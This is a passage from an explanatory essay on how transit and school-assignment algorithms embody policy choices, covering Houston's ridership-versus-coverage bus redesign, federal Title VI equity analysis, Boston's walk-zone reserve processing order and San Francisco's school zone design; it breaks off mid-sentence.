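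Consultants, METRO staff and board members then worked together to design the network. They found savings by cutting routes that ran within a quarter or half mile of each other and by sending fewer buses through downtown, according to a case study by the CDC, the US public health agency. The savings paid for a network of routes with a bus every 15 minutes all day. The CDC also noted that 94% of riders could still board at their current stop, although the bus might no longer take them where they were going.

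The board knew who would lose service. A stakeholder committee had to work out how much service would move from areas with few riders to areas with many, which also meant from shrinking neighbourhoods to growing ones. The hardest case was northeast inner Houston, where the population had been falling for years and many streets had no pavements. When METRO published the plan, residents there were "beyond furious", in Walker's words.

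Amid criticism that poor residents of the northeast were losing too much, the board raised the budget for local routes by about $12 million, or 4%, according to The Texas Tribune's *As Houston's overhaul draws new riders, other cities mulling bus changes* (2016). If the board had spent all of the increase on coverage, coverage funding would have equaled 24% of the old budget instead of 20%, which would still have left most of the cut in place. The board approved the plan on February 11, 2015, and METRO switched the whole network over on August 16, according to NACTO's *Metro Bus Network Redesign, Houston*.

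Ridership rose, but by less than Walker had hoped. Streetsblog NYC's *Ridership on the Upswing After Houston's Bus Network Redesign* (2016) reported that he had expected a gain of about 20% within two years, and that ridership in November 2015 was 4% higher than a year earlier. The Texas Tribune found that average monthly bus ridership in Houston was 3.3% higher in the ten months after the change than in the ten months before. That was better than in Austin, where ridership rose 0.5% over the same period, and Dallas, where it fell 4%.

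Even the 3.3% may be an overestimate. Streets.mn (2019) points out that the two periods cover different months. If the later one began in September, it included September and October instead of July and August, when schools are closed. US agencies also usually count boardings, so a passenger who now has to change buses is counted twice. One rider told the Texas Tribune that the new network had made getting around harder because she had to change more often. Streets.mn adds that the initial gains on buses didn't last, while those on light rail, which METRO had recently expanded, did. The redesign probably attracted some new riders, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

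### Who should choose the split

Walker thinks the split between ridership and coverage is a value judgement that elected officials or their appointees should make, rather than planners. In Human Transit's *Basics*, he suggests that an agency adopt the split as a policy, such as 60% for ridership and 40% for coverage, and says there is "no technical answer" to what it should be. In his account, coverage is justified because every district pays taxes and expects some service, and because a small number of people need it badly.

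The example of the invented town partly supports his view. If the board chooses the 80% plan, it gives up about 270 riders a day to keep a bus in the town's second outlying neighbourhood, and declines to give up about 340 to add a third. A planner can calculate these numbers, but they don't measure what a bus is worth to 5,000 people who mostly don't ride it.

However, planners still have a lot of influence over the choice, because they decide which existing routes count as ridership service and which scenarios the board sees. A reader of Walker's post on Houston objected that planners had written off areas of single-family houses as unsuited to good transit, although similar areas of Toronto had frequent buses and filled them. If the reader was right, part of the trade-off the board saw came from a mistaken forecast. Walker replied that serving everyone regardless of cost would mean spending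 thousands of times as much on a rural resident as on someone downtown. This is a good argument against serving everyone equally, but it doesn't show how many people in a Houston suburb would use a frequent bus.

Others object to treating the budget as fixed. One reader of *Basics* imagined a city with 25 avenues in each direction and only four bus routes, where no rearrangement would help much. The reader argued that telling such a city it can gain riders by moving buses around gives it an excuse not to pay for more. Walker answered that the trade-off concerns priorities within whatever budget exists. A commenter on Human Transit's *Mega-Explainer* (2015) argued that frequent service can attract enough riders to lower the subsidy for each unit of service, as had happened in Melbourne. Houston's $12 million suggests that budgets do increase when enough people are angry, though usually not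 by enough to avoid choosing between ridership and coverage.

An agency might also care most about serving poor residents, a goal that overlaps with both ridership and coverage but that neither fully captures. Christof Spieler, a METRO board member at the time, argued in a comment under Walker's post that poor Houstonians gained a great deal from the shift to ridership, because most lived in apartments in areas dense enough for frequent buses, and people who can lose a job for being late need reliable service. But poor residents of the northeast lost service under it. In Human Transit's *Just "Prioritize Ridership"*, Walker agrees that ridership and equity overlap more than they differ, but says the differences are still significant. A board that votes for 80% ridership has therefore not decided how much service poor people should get.

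He also accepts part of the journalist Matthew Yglesias's case for simply pursuing ridership. Over decades, frequent buses encourage denser building, which brings more riders and reduces the need for coverage. But the officials who choose next year's routes have to answer to people living in the city as it is now.

### Giving the problem to a program

People drew Houston's network, but an optimization program can also do it. Researchers call this the transit network design problem. The program starts from a list of possible routes. Its decision variables, the quantities it can change, are the numbers of buses on each route, n₁, n₂ and so on, where zero means that the route doesn't run. If the agency has B buses, the budget constraint is:

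n₁ + n₂ + … ≤ B

In a real city, B is more often a number of service hours, and longer routes use more of them. To pursue ridership, the program maximizes total expected ridership across all routes. This is hard because people change buses, so the value of one route depends on the others. A list of 100 possible routes allows about 10³⁰ combinations, without counting the choice of frequencies, so programs for large cities usually find a good network that may not be the best.

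A common version of the bus network design problem starts with a fixed table of trips between each pair of places and minimizes the total time those trips take. The table then matters as much as the objective. If it comes from a survey of current riders, a neighbourhood without a bus contributes no trips, so sending a bus there doesn't reduce the total.

The board's view on coverage can enter as a weight, a constraint or a division of the budget. Dividing the budget, as Houston did, works like a reserve. The three can produce the same network and still respond very differently when money runs short. Suppose the town had 20 buses and lost half of them:

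| Instruction to the program | Network with 20 buses | Network with 10 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: count each outlying neighbourhood with a bus as 150 extra riders | 8 on each main street, 4 outlying routes | 5 on each main street, no outlying routes |
| Divided budget: 80% for ridership, 20% for coverage | 8 on each main street, 4 outlying routes | 4 on each main street, 2 outlying routes |
| Constraint: at least 80% of residents near a stop | 8 on each main street, 4 outlying routes | 3 on each main street, 4 outlying routes |

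When the budget is cut, using the weight removes all bus service from the outlying neighbourhoods, because a bus on a main street becomes more valuable as buses there become scarce. Using the constraint preserves all of the outlying service, so riders on the main streets bear the whole cut. An agency that expects its budget to fall should ask for both columns before it votes.

### The service equity analysis

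Nearly every US bus network must also comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any program that receives federal money. The Federal Transit Administration's guidance, *FTA Title VI Circular 4702.1B*, requires agencies that run at least 50 vehicles at peak times in an urban area of 200,000 people or more to analyse every major service change before making it. Each agency sets its own threshold for a major change.

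In this analysis, the agency checks whether a change would have a disparate impact, meaning that it would harm one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The agency typically compares the share of a protected group that the change would harm with the share of everyone else, or the riders on the affected routes with riders across the system. In the circular's example, 60% of riders on the affected routes belong to minorities, compared with 40% across the system, so the change may have a disparate impact. The agency could still make the change if it had a substantial legitimate justification and no alternative would achieve its aim with less harm.

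Suppose the invented town moves from the 60% plan to the 80% plan and must drop two of its four outlying routes. On two of the routes 60% of riders belong to minorities, on the other two 20% do, and across the system 40% do. Dropping the first two could fail the test. Dropping one route from each pair would pass if those two routes carry equal numbers of riders. Either way, 10,000 people lose their bus. The test can change which neighbourhoods lose service, but it doesn't limit how many.

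Adegoke (2026), in *How Your City Can Pass Its Federal Transit Equity Test*, makes this objection on behalf of a late-shift worker whose last bus leaves at 7 p.m., since a cut that strands everyone equally passes the equity test. He and other researchers at Syracuse University tested instead whether each neighbourhood had a minimum of service: a route within walking distance, enough of the area near a stop, a bus every 30 minutes at rush hour, 12 hours of service a day, and a decent number of jobs within 45 minutes. A neighbourhood failed if it missed three of the five. A comparison of transit supply with demand had flagged many neighbourhoods in Philadelphia as badly served, but none of these failed the minimum test. In Dallas about four in ten of the flagged neighbourhoods failed, and in Nashville more than half did. Comparing neighbourhoods can therefore miss poor service that is shared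 equally and flag neighbourhoods that meet the minimum.

The analysis also doesn't seem to have stopped many changes in at least one large region. The Metropolitan Council, which runs most transit in Minneapolis and St Paul, found no disparate impact in its system reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 or in its 2025 redesign, Network Now. The test may have been weak, or planners may have avoided plans they expected to fail it.

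The analysis lost most of its legal force on June 11, 2026, when *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026) took effect and removed the department's ban on unintentional disparate impact. The department argued that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the ban pushed agencies to take race into account to even out results. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue over disparate impact under these regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so enforcement depended on the federal government, which has now said it won't act on such claims. Agencies should still have racial data on their riders available, and a disparity can still serve as evidence that discrimination was deliberate.

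The rule left the circular's text in place, although the department expects transit agencies to stop submitting their disparate-impact policies. On August 26 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) ordered the agencies under it to review their Title VI guidance and submit drafts within 120 days, by December 24. In early December 2026 the circular therefore still described an analysis that no longer had a legal basis. State law may partly replace that basis. *Preserving Disparate Impact for Transit*, by the civil rights organisation Public Advocates, notes that California has a similar law, and the group is telling transit agencies there what they still have to do. Elsewhere, an agency's board can keep the test as its own policy, but a later board can drop it by a simple vote.

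### What public comment changed in Queens

Residents of Queens, New York, influenced their new bus network much more at the start of the process than at the end. In December 2019, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which New York State created, published a draft plan to replace the whole network. The draft left many people "extremely pissed off", according to Streetsblog NYC's *MTA's Queens Bus Redesign* (2023). The pandemic then halted public discussion for 18 months. The MTA withdrew the draft in December 2021 and published a new one in March 2022, according to a timeline it presented to a community board (MTA, 2024).

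After another round of comments, the MTA issued a proposed final plan in December 2023 with $30 million of extra service. As in Houston, more money made the trade-off less severe. The plan raised the share of residents within a quarter mile of a bus every ten minutes or better from 60.1% to 68.9%. It also included "rush" routes, which make local stops in neighbourhoods far from the subway and then run non-stop towards a station. Skipping stops near the subway shortens the trip for people who live further out, so these routes are hard to classify as either ridership or coverage service.

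The December 2023 plan drew over 3,000 comments, by the MTA's count. The changes that followed a year later affected only a few neighbourhoods, according to Streetsblog NYC's *The Queens Bus Redesign Is Finished, Probably* (2024). Residents complained again at a last information session in January 2025, but Queens Daily Eagle's *MTA approves new Queens bus map* reports that the MTA changed nothing in response. The board approved the network that month, after more than 250 events and 18,000 comments by the MTA's count. The new routes began running in two phases that summer. By January the routes and timetables depended on one another, so restoring one resident's old stop would probably have meant changing several other people's buses too.

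## Boston's walk-zone seats: how processing order changed a compromise

In 1999, Boston's School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, settled a dispute between residents who wanted children to attend schools near home and those who wanted families to be able to choose schools further away. It did so by voting for a percentage, as Houston's transit board later did. The committee gave children within walking distance of a school (its "walk zone") priority for half of its seats and opened the other half to everyone. Yet the district's program filled the seats in an order that nobody had voted on, and at least from 2009 to 2012, that order left the priority with almost no effect on who got in.

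### The 50-50 vote

The dispute went back decades. In 1974, after Black activists sued the all-white School Committee, a federal judge ordered the city to bus children of different races to schools outside their neighbourhoods (Miller, 2026, *Mayor plans to revamp Boston's school assignment policy*). The district later divided the city into three zones and let families choose among the schools in their own zone.

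In 1999 the district stopped using race and ethnicity to place children. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, report that many people then wanted to give up school choice. The committee instead cut the share of seats with walk-zone priority from 100% to 50%. It reasoned that without racial guidelines, full priority could let local children take every seat at a school and shut out children who had no school, or too few seats, near them. The superintendent hoped the change would satisfy both factions.

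Under the policy, half the seats were "subject to walk zone preference" and the rest were "open to students outside of the walk zone". This definition doesn't cover a child who could get either kind of seat.

### Deferred acceptance

Boston originally assigned seats with a method that economists call the Boston mechanism. Each school first considered the children who had ranked it first, and used priorities only to choose among them. Suppose a child lives next to school B but prefers school A. If she ranks A first and doesn't get in, B may already be full of children who ranked it first, including some with no priority there. Ranking the schools honestly therefore risked losing both, and parents who understood this could reduce the risk by ranking B first.

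A public consultation that began in December 2003 considered six proposals for new zones. The committee adopted none of them, but it did accept a recommendation to change the algorithm. In 2005 the district switched to deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published in 1962. It works like this:

1. Each family ranks schools, and each child applies to the first school on the list.
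2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Lottery numbers break ties.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. That school compares its new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others.
4. Step 3 repeats until no school rejects anyone, and the provisional places become final.

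The child who prefers A can now try for it without risk. If A rejects her, she applies to B and displaces someone with lower priority there.

This makes the method strategy-proof, so no family can get a better school by misreporting its preferences. That guarantee can fail if a district limits how many schools a family may list, but Boston did not. Boston could therefore truthfully advise parents on the application form to list schools in their real order of preference.

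The result is also stable, meaning that no child is denied a school they prefer to their own while that school has an empty seat or admits someone with lower priority. The Boston mechanism had neither property, and the district argued for replacing it largely because families shouldn't need to be good at strategy to get a good school.

Deferred acceptance doesn't determine what the priorities should be, and an assignment can be stable with respect to priorities that nobody would have chosen.

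### Ten seats and twenty children

When a school has both reserved and open seats, the program needs a rule for which to fill first, because a walk-zone child may qualify for both. Suppose a school has ten seats, five of them reserved for the walk zone. Twenty children apply and are numbered 1 to 20 by lottery, with walk-zone children holding the odd numbers and the others holding the even ones.

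| Method | Reserved seats go to | Open seats go to | Walk-zone children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery, no reserve | none | 1 to 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reserved seats first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Open seats first | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 2 |

If the program fills the reserved seats first, it gives them to the five walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers. All five would have got in without a reserve. The remaining walk-zone children have numbers 11 or worse, so every open seat goes to a child from outside the walk zone. The same ten children get in as in a plain lottery.

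If the program fills the open seats first, children 1, 3 and 5 get open seats because of their lottery numbers. The reserved seats then go to five more walk-zone children, three of whom (11, 13 and 15) would otherwise have missed out. Children 6, 8 and 10, who live outside the walk zone, lose their places.

Bad lottery numbers are only part of the reason. Even if the school drew new lottery numbers after filling the reserved seats, walk-zone children would be outnumbered in the competition for open seats because half of their group had already taken reserved ones. The remaining five would compete with ten others for five seats and could expect to win only one or two.

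The order therefore changes what walk-zone children gain from the reserve. Filling reserved seats first guarantees them at least half the places if enough of them apply, but has no effect when they would have won half anyway. Filling open seats first gives them half the places plus any they win in open competition.

According to *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), Indian engineering colleges that reserve places for disadvantaged castes fill regular places first. An applicant who qualifies without the reserve gets a regular place, so the reserved ones go to people who would otherwise miss out. In a 1975 case before India's Supreme Court, one judge worried that a "top creamy layer" of a disadvantaged group would take the benefits. Boston's program filled reserved seats first, with a small exception for children who had siblings at a school but lived outside its walk zone.

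### What Boston's numbers showed

Half the seats were reserved for walk-zone children and the other half were open to everyone, so walk-zone children should have taken well over half the places at popular schools. Their share stayed at around 50%, which gave the district a clue that something was odd.

To find out why, Dur and colleagues reran the assignment under other rules, using the real applications from 2009 to 2012 and the district's original lottery numbers. They could keep families' rankings fixed because a strategy-proof method gives families no reason to rank schools differently when the priorities change. The table gives the share of applicants who got a school in their walk zone. K1 is kindergarten for four-year-olds and K2 is for five-year-olds.

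| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Half the seats reserved, open seats first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Walk-zone priority at every seat | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

(The K1 figures are low partly because about a quarter of applicants got no school in this round.)

Abolishing the walk-zone priority would have changed the assignment of only 3% of K1 applicants, while extending it to every seat would have changed 19%. If Boston had filled open seats first, it could have produced its actual results by reserving only about 5 to 10% of seats for walk-zone applicants. Filling open seats first while keeping the 50-50 split would have sent 640 more of the 8,333 K1 applicants to walk-zone schools over the four years.

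These gains would have meant worse assignments for other children. In the 2013 version of their paper, Dur and colleagues found that the order mainly changed which children got their first choice, second choice and so on, with almost no effect on how many did.

Filling reserved seats later, or adding more of them, never lowers the number of walk-zone children at the school that makes the change. But the children it displaces apply elsewhere and displace others, so the total number of children at schools in their own walk zones can fall. Dur and colleagues constructed an example with three schools in which this happens, though Boston's totals showed no such drop.

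### How both sides used the discovery

In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino promised a "radically different" system that would send children to schools closer to home. The district proposed five plans that autumn. Four would have divided the city into 6, 9, 11 or 23 zones, and the fifth would have abolished choice. The discussion involved more than 70 public meetings and over 3,000 parents. Critics feared that smaller zones would shut children from poor neighbourhoods out of good schools.

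Some supporters of neighbourhood schools already suspected that too few children were getting into schools near home, but couldn't explain why. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, two of the economists who did the research, took early results to district staff, and the mayor's advisory committee heard about them in January 2013. Dur and colleagues describe what happened next.

District staff immediately recommended a "compromise" order, which fills half the reserved seats, then all the open seats, then the other half of the reserved seats. With 100 seats, 50 of them reserved, and the same alternating lottery, this order admits 63 walk-zone children, compared with 50 when the reserved seats go first and 75 when they go last. In Boston's K1 data, the compromise result was also halfway between the results of the other two orders.

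Supporters of neighbourhood schools said that the error had kept hundreds of children out of local schools, and that only changing the order would honour the 1999 vote. Some supporters of choice fought to keep the old order. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional planning agency, argued that any extra advantage for walk-zone children would hurt Black and Hispanic pupils, who relied more on schools outside their walk zones. Other supporters of choice wanted to abolish the walk-zone priority because it did so little. City councillor John Connolly asked why anyone would bother to remove it if that changed nothing.

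The mayor's committee recommended keeping the existing order and returning to the issue in two years. Superintendent Carol Johnson overruled it on March 13, 2013, and recommended dropping the walk-zone priority. She said the priority didn't help children attend schools closer to home, although people may have thought it did, and that the new system should work "in an honest and transparent way". That system would also limit most families to schools fairly near their homes, so she saw no need for a second preference based on distance. The district voted that month to abolish the priority for elementary and middle schools. Grade 9 kept the 50-50 split and the old order.

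Johnson's decision also answers Connolly's question. A reserve that has no effect under one processing order can have a large effect if someone later reverses the order, perhaps without a public vote.

### Whose mistake was it?

The program followed its instructions. It gave walk-zone children priority for half the seats, and every assignment was stable given those priorities. If the committee meant only to guarantee local children half the places, the program did what the committee wanted, and the guarantee was rarely needed. Among K1 children who got a place, 63% were at a school in their walk zone.

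Dur and colleagues reject this reading and think Boston clearly never meant to choose an order that undermined the reserve. The district's staff wanted to change the order as soon as they learned what it did, which supports this view. The 1999 policy also promised open competition for the other half of the seats, but the walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers had been placed in reserved seats before that competition began.

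But the committee probably never decided whether open seats should go first. It was trying to satisfy two factions, and they wanted opposite answers when the question came up in 2013. Whoever wrote or configured the program had to choose an order, and may have seen the choice as a technical detail. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) dates the flawed implementation to 2005–2013, but notes that it is unclear whether the district had applied the priority properly under the old mechanism, so the problem may have begun earlier.

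The committee might have chosen badly even if somebody had asked it to decide the processing order. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, in *Reversing Reserves*, asked 1,013 people to choose between pairs of reserve systems. The participants belonged to the group that the reserve favoured and had a financial incentive to pick the system that gave them the best chance of admission, but misunderstanding was still widespread. A committee could easily make the same mistakes even with a complete written description of the rule.

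District staff would have helped the committee more by showing it results. They could have run one year's applications with and without the reserve and seen that almost nothing changed. They could then have asked whether the committee wanted about 47% of four-year-olds at a school in their walk zone, or about 55%. That question is much easier to understand than one about processing order, though it might have made the 1999 compromise impossible. Diane Coyle's worry that compromises depend on ignoring contradictions fits Boston well, since the 50-50 split in elementary and middle schools lasted only about two months after the advisory committee learned how it worked.

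### How Boston assigns pupils in 2026

The new system, the home-based plan, took effect in the 2014–15 school year, according to the Boston Area Research Initiative (2025), and is still in force. It replaced the three zones with a separate list of schools for each child. Under Boston Public Schools' *Student Assignment Policy*, the list for kindergarten to grade 8 includes every school within a mile of home, plus nearby high-quality schools if needed. High schools remain open to the whole city.

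Such a list restricts choice more firmly than the walk-zone priority did. A child from across a zone could previously compete for an open seat at a popular school, but now can't apply if the school isn't on their list. But living next door to a school no longer gives a child priority over others who have it on their lists.

The results are still very unequal. Miller cites a 2024 analysis by the radio station WBUR that found white pupils were twice as likely as Black pupils to attend schools in the top two of the district's quality tiers. Assignment rules may not be the main cause. Boston College's *economist studies school choice* describes Mariana Laverde's research on data from 2010 to 2013. In her models, removing both the priority for nearby children and the limits on which schools families could choose barely changed racial gaps in access to high-achieving schools. Changing where pupils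 lived cut the gaps by about half. The priority hardly worked in those years, which makes the first result less surprising, but she also removed the limits on choice.

In January 2026 Mayor Michelle Wu promised to make assignment "simpler and more predictable" and to reduce the time children spend on buses. Barbara Fields, a former district administrator, objected that each change had left Black and brown pupils with fewer options. Wu's administration planned to start in the spring by updating the quality tiers, which help determine the schools on each child's list.

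How the School Committee is governed may also change. On December 2, 2026, the City Council voted 11 to 1 to seek a change, as Miller (2026) reports in *Council approves home rule petition on school governance*. The state legislature must approve the change.

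## San Francisco's school assignment: diversity, predictability and proximity

In Boston, a detail of the program undid the School Committee's compromise. San Francisco's program mostly gave families the schools they asked for, as its designers intended. But the city's elected school board had adopted it mainly to integrate the schools, and they became more segregated. In 2020 the board approved a replacement that Stanford researchers had helped design to promote diversity, predictability and proximity. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) never implemented it, and in October 2026 a board with different members voted for a different approach.

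### Citywide choice

The district assigns about 5,000 kindergarten children a year to 159 programs at 72 elementary schools. It used to bus children to desegregate its schools, until a coalition of parents sued, according to Mission Local's *Meet the S.F. school board candidates* (2026). Since 2011 families have been able to rank as many schools as they like, anywhere in the city. The board wanted this system to reverse racial isolation, keep underserved children from ending up in the same schools, give everyone fair access to what the district offers, and be transparent at every stage.

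When a program has more applicants than seats, the district applies tie-breakers in an order that *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) sets out:

1. younger siblings of children at the school
2. children who live in the school's attendance area (the neighbourhood around it) and already go to pre-kindergarten there
3. children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores, who have this priority at every school in the city
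4. other children from the attendance area

A lottery settles any remaining ties.

Unlike Boston's committee, San Francisco's policymakers saw what the order would do before they chose it. In 2014 they considered putting local children ahead of children from low-scoring tracts. Matt Kasman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, showed them simulations in which the change set back fair access to good schools, and they rejected it, according to Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*

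The priority for low-scoring tracts was not enough to integrate the schools. About 52% of elementary pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, a common measure of poverty in US schools, but the share differed from the average by more than 15% at more than 70% of schools. In December 2018 the board found that segregation had increased under citywide choice and resolved to replace that system.

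### The families the designers imagined

In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi looked for the reasons by interviewing 13 parents, analysing 12 Reddit threads about the system and examining data on 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017.

The system did very well for disadvantaged children by their families' own rankings. Of the applicants from low-scoring tracts, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the schools where children from these tracts enrolled had, on average, 45% of third graders meeting the state's standard in English, compared with 57% at the schools where other children enrolled. The average at the disadvantaged children's neighbourhood schools was about 32%, so many of them reached better schools than the ones nearby. The priority couldn't help a child whose family never listed a better school.

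The designers had assumed that all families could take part equally. One parent without a car described being offered a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs, and said there was no way to manage that in the rain. Another said that touring schools was "like a full time job". Families from low-scoring tracts listed 5.5 schools on average, and other families listed 11.6. Some families may have listed few schools because they were confident, since almost everyone with the priority got their first choice, but some may have lacked the time to research more.

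Other assumptions failed too. The district expected families to accept their assignments once they understood the procedure, but none of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it, and one said it "could be bingo in the background". Economists expected competition for pupils to improve weak schools, but parents relied heavily on reputation and stereotypes, and the district ended up with elementary schools of 100 to nearly 700 pupils. The attendance-area priority was supposed to let children go to school near home, but some schools had fewer seats than their areas had children.

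Robertson and her co-authors also found parents trading strategies for getting better assignments. The researchers treated this as a departure from theory, because the standard matching methods give families no reason to misreport their preferences. The parents may have been right that strategy could help them. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022) report in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* that the district used a modified version of one such method until 2018, and that this version could give families a reason to misreport. On their recommendation, the district switched in 2019 to deferred acceptance, the method Boston uses.

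The interviews provide little evidence about the families the board most wanted to help. Of the twelve parents who described their backgrounds, none was Black, only one reported a low income, and all lived in households where someone had a bachelor's degree. Robertson and her co-authors acknowledge this gap. The application data cover disadvantaged families much better, but they show only which schools a family listed, not why.

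### What a ranked list leaves out

Robertson and Salehi argue that following families' rankings does not in itself make a program democratic. Using such a program means assuming that each family has settled preferences, that a ranking captures everything the family needs, and that combining the rankings produces what is best for the group.

San Francisco's experience counts most clearly against the last of these. Families' lists of preferred schools differed so much by race and income that the schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice. A parent who wanted an integrated school could list one that was already integrated, but could not use the form to ask other families to help create one.

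The form also gave parents no way to express some of the most important demands. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their own communities to find good schools, and it wanted strong programs in neighbourhoods that lacked them. A parent who agreed with the council could submit the same list of schools as one who simply preferred a school across town.

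Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families indicate how much they care about features such as distance or language programs, giving them a say in the order of the tie-breakers, and holding public deliberations about the system's goals. Deliberation also takes time, so the parents who had no time to tour schools could easily be left out again unless the district made it much easier to take part.

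But the policy was a democratic input as well as the rankings, because an elected board set it. The board's first aim was to reduce racial isolation, yet the program pursued that aim only through a tie-breaker, which mattered only when a school had more applicants than seats. The board therefore made its main goal depend on where families chose to apply.

### Three goals and how to measure them

The redesign took two years and included 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*. The board settled on diversity, predictability and proximity. The Stanford team then worked with district staff and experts on educational inequality to turn each goal into numbers:

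| Goal | What the board wanted | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Schools that reflect the whole district, without minority children concentrated in poor schools | Share of Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children at high-poverty schools, where eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch is more than 15% above the district average |
| Predictability | Less uncertainty for families about where their child will go | Average share of programs at which a child's admission comes down to a lottery |
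| Proximity | A chance for every child to go to school close to home | Average distance to the assigned school; share of children within half a mile |

All of these are proxies, and the one for predictability is probably the loosest. Parents had complained that they could neither foresee the result nor understand the system, and counting lotteries addresses only the first complaint.

The researchers also measured choice, mainly by the share of children who got one of their three favourite programs citywide, although the board had not made choice a goal.

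### Drawing the zones

The district's staff had suggested dividing the city into zones and letting families choose only among the schools in their own zone. Allman and colleagues wrote a program to draw the zones from the 58 existing attendance areas. If area j has cⱼ seats and nⱼ children, the program's objective is:

maximize y, where Σ(cⱼ − nⱼ) ≥ y in every zone

The sum covers the areas in the zone, so y is the number of spare seats in the zone that has the fewest. Diversity enters as a constraint:

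δA ≤ Σaⱼnⱼ / Σnⱼ ≤ ΔA in every zone

Here aⱼ is the share of children in area j who are, for example, eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, A is the district average, and δ and Δ are the limits. With an average of 52% and limits of 0.85 and 1.15, between 44% and 60% of the children in every zone must be eligible. Other constraints keep the zones similar in size, balance their schools' test scores and limit travel.

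The board considered diversity its most important goal, but the program maximizes spare seats and gives no preference to more diverse maps among those within the diversity limits. The researchers compensated by running it many times with different limits. They then simulated how families would choose under each map and kept the maps on the trade-off curve between diversity and proximity, from which district staff made their selection.

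The board also required zones to be contiguous and look compact, even if this made diversity or proximity worse. This requirement wasn't one of the three goals, but as a constraint it took priority over all of them. The board may have had good reasons, since compact zones are easier for families to understand and cheaper to serve by bus.

The researchers found that zones with six to eight neighbourhood schools worked best, which meant dividing the city into about nine zones. Smaller zones, with four to six schools, generally couldn't overcome the segregation of the neighbourhoods themselves. In larger zones, with nine to eleven schools, children travelled further and families' choices separated the children again.

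Choice can segregate schools even in a balanced zone. For example, a zone might have two 60-seat schools, 60 children from poorer blocks and 60 from richer ones. Suppose 54 of the richer children and 30 of the poorer ones rank School A first. A lottery would give A about 39 richer and 21 poorer children, leaving B with about 21 richer and 39 poorer. If A reserves 30 seats for each group, both schools end up with 30 of each. But if only 20 of the poorer families list A, it can admit at most 20 of their children, however many seats it reserves.

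The researchers tested a policy that used reserves of this kind. Legal restrictions and practical difficulties kept the district from using the characteristics of individual children, so the researchers sorted city blocks into three categories by income, ethnicity, test scores and similar data. Each school then reserved seats for each category in proportion to that category's share of the zone. A well-off family on a poor block would therefore count as poor, which is a problem in a city that is gentrifying quickly.

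### Predicting what families would choose

Nobody knew how families would rank schools under a system that didn't exist yet, so Allman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the lists that families had submitted from 2014 to 2018. It gives each program p a score u(p) for each child, based on distance, siblings, language and the general popularity of the school. The chance that the family ranks the program first is:

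P(p) = e^u(p) / Σ e^u(q)

where the sum covers every program q that is open to the child. The largest effect comes from having a sibling at the program. Distance enters through its square root, with a coefficient of −2.8 for most families and −3.0 for those from low-scoring tracts. If two programs are otherwise equally attractive, and one is a mile away and the other four miles, most families are e^2.8, or about 16, times as likely to rank the nearer one first. For families from low-scoring tracts the figure is about 20.

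The model doesn't capture why a family avoids distant schools. If a parent has no car, distance is an obstacle, but it appears in the model as a preference for staying close to home. A zone that keeps the family near home then seems to suit it well, although the family might have chosen differently if there had been a school bus.

The researchers also had every simulated family list seven programs, because this reproduced the real assignments of 2018–19 better than the alternatives they tried, including separate averages for each ethnic group. Real white families listed 15.9 programs on average that year, Asian families 7.3, Latino families 6.1 and Black families 3.4. Simulated Black families therefore listed about twice as many programs as real ones, so the simulation may make their options look better than they were.

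Two more assumptions probably matter most. The model keeps each school's popularity fixed, while the district hoped that zones would lead families to invest in their local schools and make them more popular. The model also leaves out families who leave the public system because they dislike their options. About 20% of families who apply don't enrol, and if zones increased the number of well-off families who leave, the schools would be less diverse than the simulation predicts.

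### No policy wins on everything

Allman and colleagues ran the applications of 4,772 children from 2018–19 through each policy 100 times with different lottery numbers. They compared zones, zones with reserves, and a citywide system that gave children from disadvantaged blocks priority at every school:

| Measure | Actual 2018–19 results | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide choice with new priorities |
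|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority children at high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.35 miles | 1.29 miles | 1.91 miles |
| Children within half a mile of school | 34% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| Programs that come down to a lottery | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| Children with a top-three program | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

("Minority" here means Black, Latino or Pacific Islander, and the lottery figures cover general education programs only.)

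Zones with reserves cut the concentration of minority children in high-poverty schools by more than half, but many more families missed out on their favourite programs. The citywide system did equally well on this measure of diversity and better on choice, but children travelled half a mile further on average than in 2018–19. Zones with reserves slightly shortened the average trip but reduced the share of children within half a mile of school, so their effect on proximity depends on how it is measured.

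On the measures in the table, zones with reserves do at least as well as the citywide system on diversity, predictability and proximity, and worse only on choice. The board left choice off its list of goals, which largely decided the matter in favor of zones.

But combining Black and Latino children in one measure hides a large difference between them:

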